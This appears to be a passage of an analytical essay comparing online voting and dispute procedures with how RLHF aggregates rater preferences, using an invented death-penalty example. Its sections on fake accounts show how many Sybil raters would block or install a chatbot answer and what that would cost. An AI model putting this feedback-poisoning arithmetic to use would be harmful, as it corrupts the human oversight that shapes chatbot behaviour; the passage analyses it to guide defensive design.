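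A reward model fitted to these comparisons would score X 0.27 points above Z, and Z 0.27 points above Y. At β = 5, if all three answers were equally likely before training, the trained chatbot would give X 76% of the time, Z 19% and Y 5%. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) shows that developers can replace the usual training formula with others that correspond to different voting rules. But any voting rule that always picks an answer preferred to each of the others in pairwise comparisons would also pick X.

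As in the earlier example about eating meat, extra answers and dishonest rankings can change the winner. If someone adds a slightly worse version of Z, which everyone ranks just below the original, Z wins the Borda count by 200 points to 180. Fleisig and colleagues call this tactic strategic nomination. If 21 members of side B instead pretend to like Z best, Z beats X by 121 to 120.

A jury of 13 would pick X 77% of the time, which is also how often 13 jurors who are each right 60% of the time would reach the right verdict. Here, though, the 60% is only the chance that a juror belongs to side A. A jury of 31 would pick X 87% of the time because it would resemble the population more closely, not judge better. Two juries of 13 would reach different verdicts about 35% of the time, even if everyone followed the rules.

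Few procedures openly count comments, because doing so directly rewards persistence, but a staff member skimming a long thread may do it unintentionally. The Polymarket Guide warns voters that some users may repeat the same points to influence opinion. A Wikipedia closer would try to weigh the arguments instead, and Wikipedia's advice on closing discussions helps explain why some types of argument are stronger than others. Weighing arguments works when a policy ranks them. No policy establishes whether retribution matters more than the risk of executing an innocent person, so the closer would probably have to find no consensus.

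In the token vote, the large holder has 25% and the other 99 raters have about 0.76% each. Side B's 54.5% is a simple majority but falls short of the 65% UMA requires. According to UMA, when the system launched, voters could delete a question after four inconclusive rounds. But the penalty for losing could break the deadlock. If 14 members of side A expected Y to win and switched to avoid the penalty, Y would have 65.2%.

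The rule that requires approval from both groups picks Z, but this result depends mostly on what raters are asked. A plain count of approvals would also pick Z, with 100 against 60 for X and 40 for Y. Grouping the raters changes the result only if many members of side A stop accepting Z. If only 15 of the 60 still accepted it, X would win the plain count by 60 to 55, but Z would still have the higher approval in its less favorable group, at 25% compared with zero for X.

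Z isn't a neutral winner either. Choosing it gives 60 people their second choice so that 40 people can avoid their last. Someone who considers executions a grave wrong may reasonably think this is a bad trade.

### Blocking and installing an answer

Suppose the developer publishes an answer only if at least 80% of each group approves of it. Someone who wants X creates false accounts that pose as members of side B, approve of X and reject Z. With ten such accounts, 40 of the 50 apparent members of side B approve of Z, exactly 80%. An eleventh account lowers this to 78% and blocks Z.

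Getting X chosen takes far more. With 41 accounts, X has more approval than Z in side B, so it would win if the developer simply picked the answer with the highest approval in its less favorable group. To meet the 80% requirement, X needs 160 accounts. In general, if side B has n genuine members who all accept Z and reject X, and the required share is t, the number of false accounts k must satisfy

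- k > n × (1 − t) / t to block Z
- k ≥ n × t / (1 − t) to get X approved

| Required approval in each group | Accounts needed to block Z | Accounts needed to get X approved |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 27 | 60 |
| 80% | 11 | 160 |
| 90% | 5 | 360 |

Blocking X is easier than installing it because an attacker only has to push disagreement above the small amount the rule allows. To install X under the 80% rule, the attacker has to outnumber the genuine members who reject it by four to one. Raising the required percentage makes installing harder and blocking easier.

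Genuine raters can also block an answer. Nine members of side B, or 9% of all raters, could stop Z by withdrawing their approval. This is a drawback of protecting the smaller group, and the developer can't tell from the ratings whether the nine are sincere.

In *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020) study the same tradeoff for votes on whether to change the status quo. They call the genuine voters' ability to keep the status quo "safety" and their ability to change it "liveness". In one example, three genuine voters and two fake ones vote on a proposal. Under majority rule, the fake voters and one genuine supporter can pass it against the wishes of the other two. Requiring more than 90% support prevents this, but it lets the fake voters veto a change that all three genuine voters want.

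Low turnout gives the fake voters more power. If two of the three genuine voters stay away, the fake voters can win a majority vote by two to one. Meir and colleagues counter this by adding imaginary votes for the status quo. Two such votes would defeat the proposal by three to two if the remaining genuine voter opposed it.

According to *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017), a supermajority rule can keep fake voters from forcing a change and still let genuine voters make one, as long as fewer than a third of the voters are fake. If everyone votes and 20% of the voters are fake, a proposal that only half of the genuine voters support can get 20% + 40% = 60% of the vote, so the threshold has to be at least 60%. The genuine voters can exceed that if more than three quarters of them agree. If a third of the voters are fake, the threshold rises to two thirds, which the genuine voters can't exceed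 even if they all agree.

Rules that count each group separately are easier to attack because an attacker can concentrate false accounts in the smaller group. The 11 accounts that block Z are 10% of all raters but 22% of side B.

### What happens when no answer passes

When X, the social network, withholds a note, the post appears without it, but a chatbot still has to give some reply. If the developer falls back on a majority vote, blocking the balanced answer puts side A's answer in its place, so 11 false accounts can achieve what would otherwise take 160. If the developer keeps the chatbot's current behavior instead, whichever side prefers that behavior can block a change with only a few false accounts.

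The developer should therefore choose the fallback before anyone votes. Making the balanced answer the default would reverse the attacker's advantage, because opponents would then have to get their own answer approved. But it would also settle much of the dispute in advance, so the developer should disclose this choice.

### How deployed rules differ

The 80% rule is simpler than any deployed bridging rule. It assumes that the developer knows everyone's side, whereas Community Notes infers it from past ratings. Laprevotte shows that in the Community Notes formula, a favorable rating lowers the score of a note near the threshold if the rating exceeds its predicted value by less than 0.40. For example, a note scores 0.40 if it has 20 ratings that exceed their predicted values by an average of 0.58. One more rating that exceeds its predicted value by 0.20 lowers the score to 0.39.

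A few added ratings can also be enough to get a borderline Community Note published. Using the formula alone, Selvam and colleagues calculated that 27% to 32% of recent notes below the threshold could be raised above it with fewer than ten added ratings each. Many of these notes were already close to the threshold, whereas in the invented case every genuine member of side B rejects X. They also calculated that a handful of hostile ratings could bring many published notes below the threshold.

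Under X's other rules, a published note sometimes has to fall below 0.39, rather than 0.40, to lose its status, which makes removal slightly harder. But if many raters attach critical labels to a note, such as one for unreliable sources, the required score rises to 0.50, so an attacker who uses the labels may need fewer ratings. Columbia Journalism Review describes a likely example of blocking, the Telegram campaign against the note about Jacqueline Kennedy.

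Manipulating the result in either direction would be cheap. Selvam and colleagues estimate that an account with a verified phone number costs about $3 a month and a rating about five cents. At those prices, 11 accounts would cost about $34 and 160 about $490, not including the work of making them look like members of side B. Checking who the raters are, or selecting them at random, would therefore protect a developer better than adjusting the threshold.

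Blocking may also leave a visible pattern. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, the share of the targeted side's notes that X would publish fell from about 20% to 1%, while the other side's share rose slightly. A developer could look for a similar drop in approval of answers that favor one side. The developer would need an independent way to classify the answers, because Truong and colleagues found that the formula's own estimates of each note's position can be inaccurate.

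### The real cases side by side

The invented case holds people's opinions fixed and changes only the rule. In the real cases, the questions, the voters and their incentives differed too.

| | Taobao juries | Wikipedia discussions | Wikipedia arbitrators and administrators | UMA votes | Community Notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of question | Facts and rules, occasionally values | Rules, often mixed with values | Conduct, with effects on content | Facts, sometimes with unclear wording | Facts, and whether a note is helpful |
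| Independence of votes | High, with random assignment and hidden tallies | Low, because everyone reads the same thread | Low, because supporters can apply pressure | Encrypted votes, but holders can announce theirs | Separate ratings, but groups can coordinate elsewhere |
| Stake in the outcome | No reward for winning, but jurors are buyers or sellers | Editors want their preferred wording | Arbitrators face elections, and Croatian administrators protected their own power | Penalties for losing, and often bets | Political sympathies, and writing rights that depend on matching outcomes |
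| Weight of repeated participation | One vote per case, but a few jurors decide most cases | No formal weight, but persistence can wear others down | Long service can bring leniency | None for activity, because tokens decide | One rating per note, with a check on the most active raters |
| Appeal | To customer service, rarely used | Complaints to the closer, with arbitration only for conduct | Croatian editors had to turn to other editions | None after the final vote, though Polymarket once refunded losers | None, but a note's status can change for two weeks |
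| Observed failure | Small in-group bias, and sellers' distrust | A third of requests for comment went stale | Capture of the Croatian edition | Premature settlement of the mineral deal bet | Accurate notes that never appeared |

Ranking the procedures by the last row would be a mistake because the entries rest on different amounts of evidence. The bias listed for Taobao was found in an analysis of every refund dispute over 21 months, while UMA's entry describes a single notorious bet. Researchers can also find more failures when a procedure publishes its data.

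Secret voting probably worked better at Taobao than at UMA because Taobao didn't reward jurors for matching the majority.

Giving each person one vote per case doesn't give everyone equal influence either. Kwan and colleagues report that more than 4.3 million people had registered as Taobao jurors by the end of 2018, but fewer than half had ever voted, and a small group cast most of the votes on refunds. This did little harm on Taobao because frequent jurors showed less bias. But practice wouldn't make frequent raters' values on the death penalty more representative, so a developer should limit how much of the data on such a question comes from any one person.

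### Where the comparison with AI feedback breaks down

A Taobao verdict decides who gets the money in one dispute. A reward model learns from human judgments to score answers that nobody has judged, and those scores may shape millions of replies. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) treats this need to score unjudged answers as the main difference between an election and RLHF. An election has a fixed list of candidates and usually needs one winner. In RLHF, each rater sees only a few of the possible answers, but the developer needs scores for all of them.

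Misinterpreting people's choices can therefore affect answers on other subjects. Suppose a reward model scores answers only on whether they take a side and whether they favor side A on the death penalty. If raters compare all three answers, the best fit gives 0.27 points for favoring side A and nothing for taking a side. If they compare only X and Z, there is no way to tell which feature won X its 60 votes. The model might split the 0.41-point lead evenly and give every one-sided answer a bonus of 0.20 points. On an unrelated question, at β = 5, the chatbot would then choose a one-sided answer over an otherwise equally likely balanced one 73% of the time.

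No voting rule can prevent this, because the error arises after the votes have been counted. Dai and Fleisig therefore separate the problem of combining judgments when people disagree from the problem of applying the result to new answers. They write that RLHF research has concentrated almost entirely on the second problem. The online cases mostly provide evidence on the first. A developer can reduce the risk of a wrong generalization by including all three kinds of answer, asking raters for their reasons, and testing the trained model on other contested questions.

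The options also change during training. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites Dai and Fleisig's point that a language model may be updated while people are still rating its answers. Raters may have chosen between X and Z, but the next version might write a fourth answer that sounds balanced but favors side A. Their earlier approval of Z doesn't show that they would accept the new answer, so the developer has to ask them again.

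Dai and Fleisig consider strategic voting a less pressing concern when there are very many possible answers and the result is a set of scores. This is plausible for one rater who wants to promote one answer. It is less plausible for a coordinated minority that marks down every argument for one side, because the reward model could learn that pattern from thousands of different comparisons.

An online dispute has known parties, such as a buyer and a seller. Each can present evidence, and the loser knows whom to complain to. A chatbot's answer about the death penalty may affect users on both sides of the issue, relatives of murder victims, prisoners, and people who never use the chatbot. The developer can't notify them all, and most will never learn that raters judged the answer.

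eBay knew the parties to each dispute, so it could find neutral jurors by excluding anyone who had traded with the buyer or seller, and still have plenty of people left. On the death penalty, almost everyone who has thought about the question leans toward one side or the other. Excluding them would leave mostly people who have given it little thought, so a developer has to include both sides openly and decide how much weight to give each.
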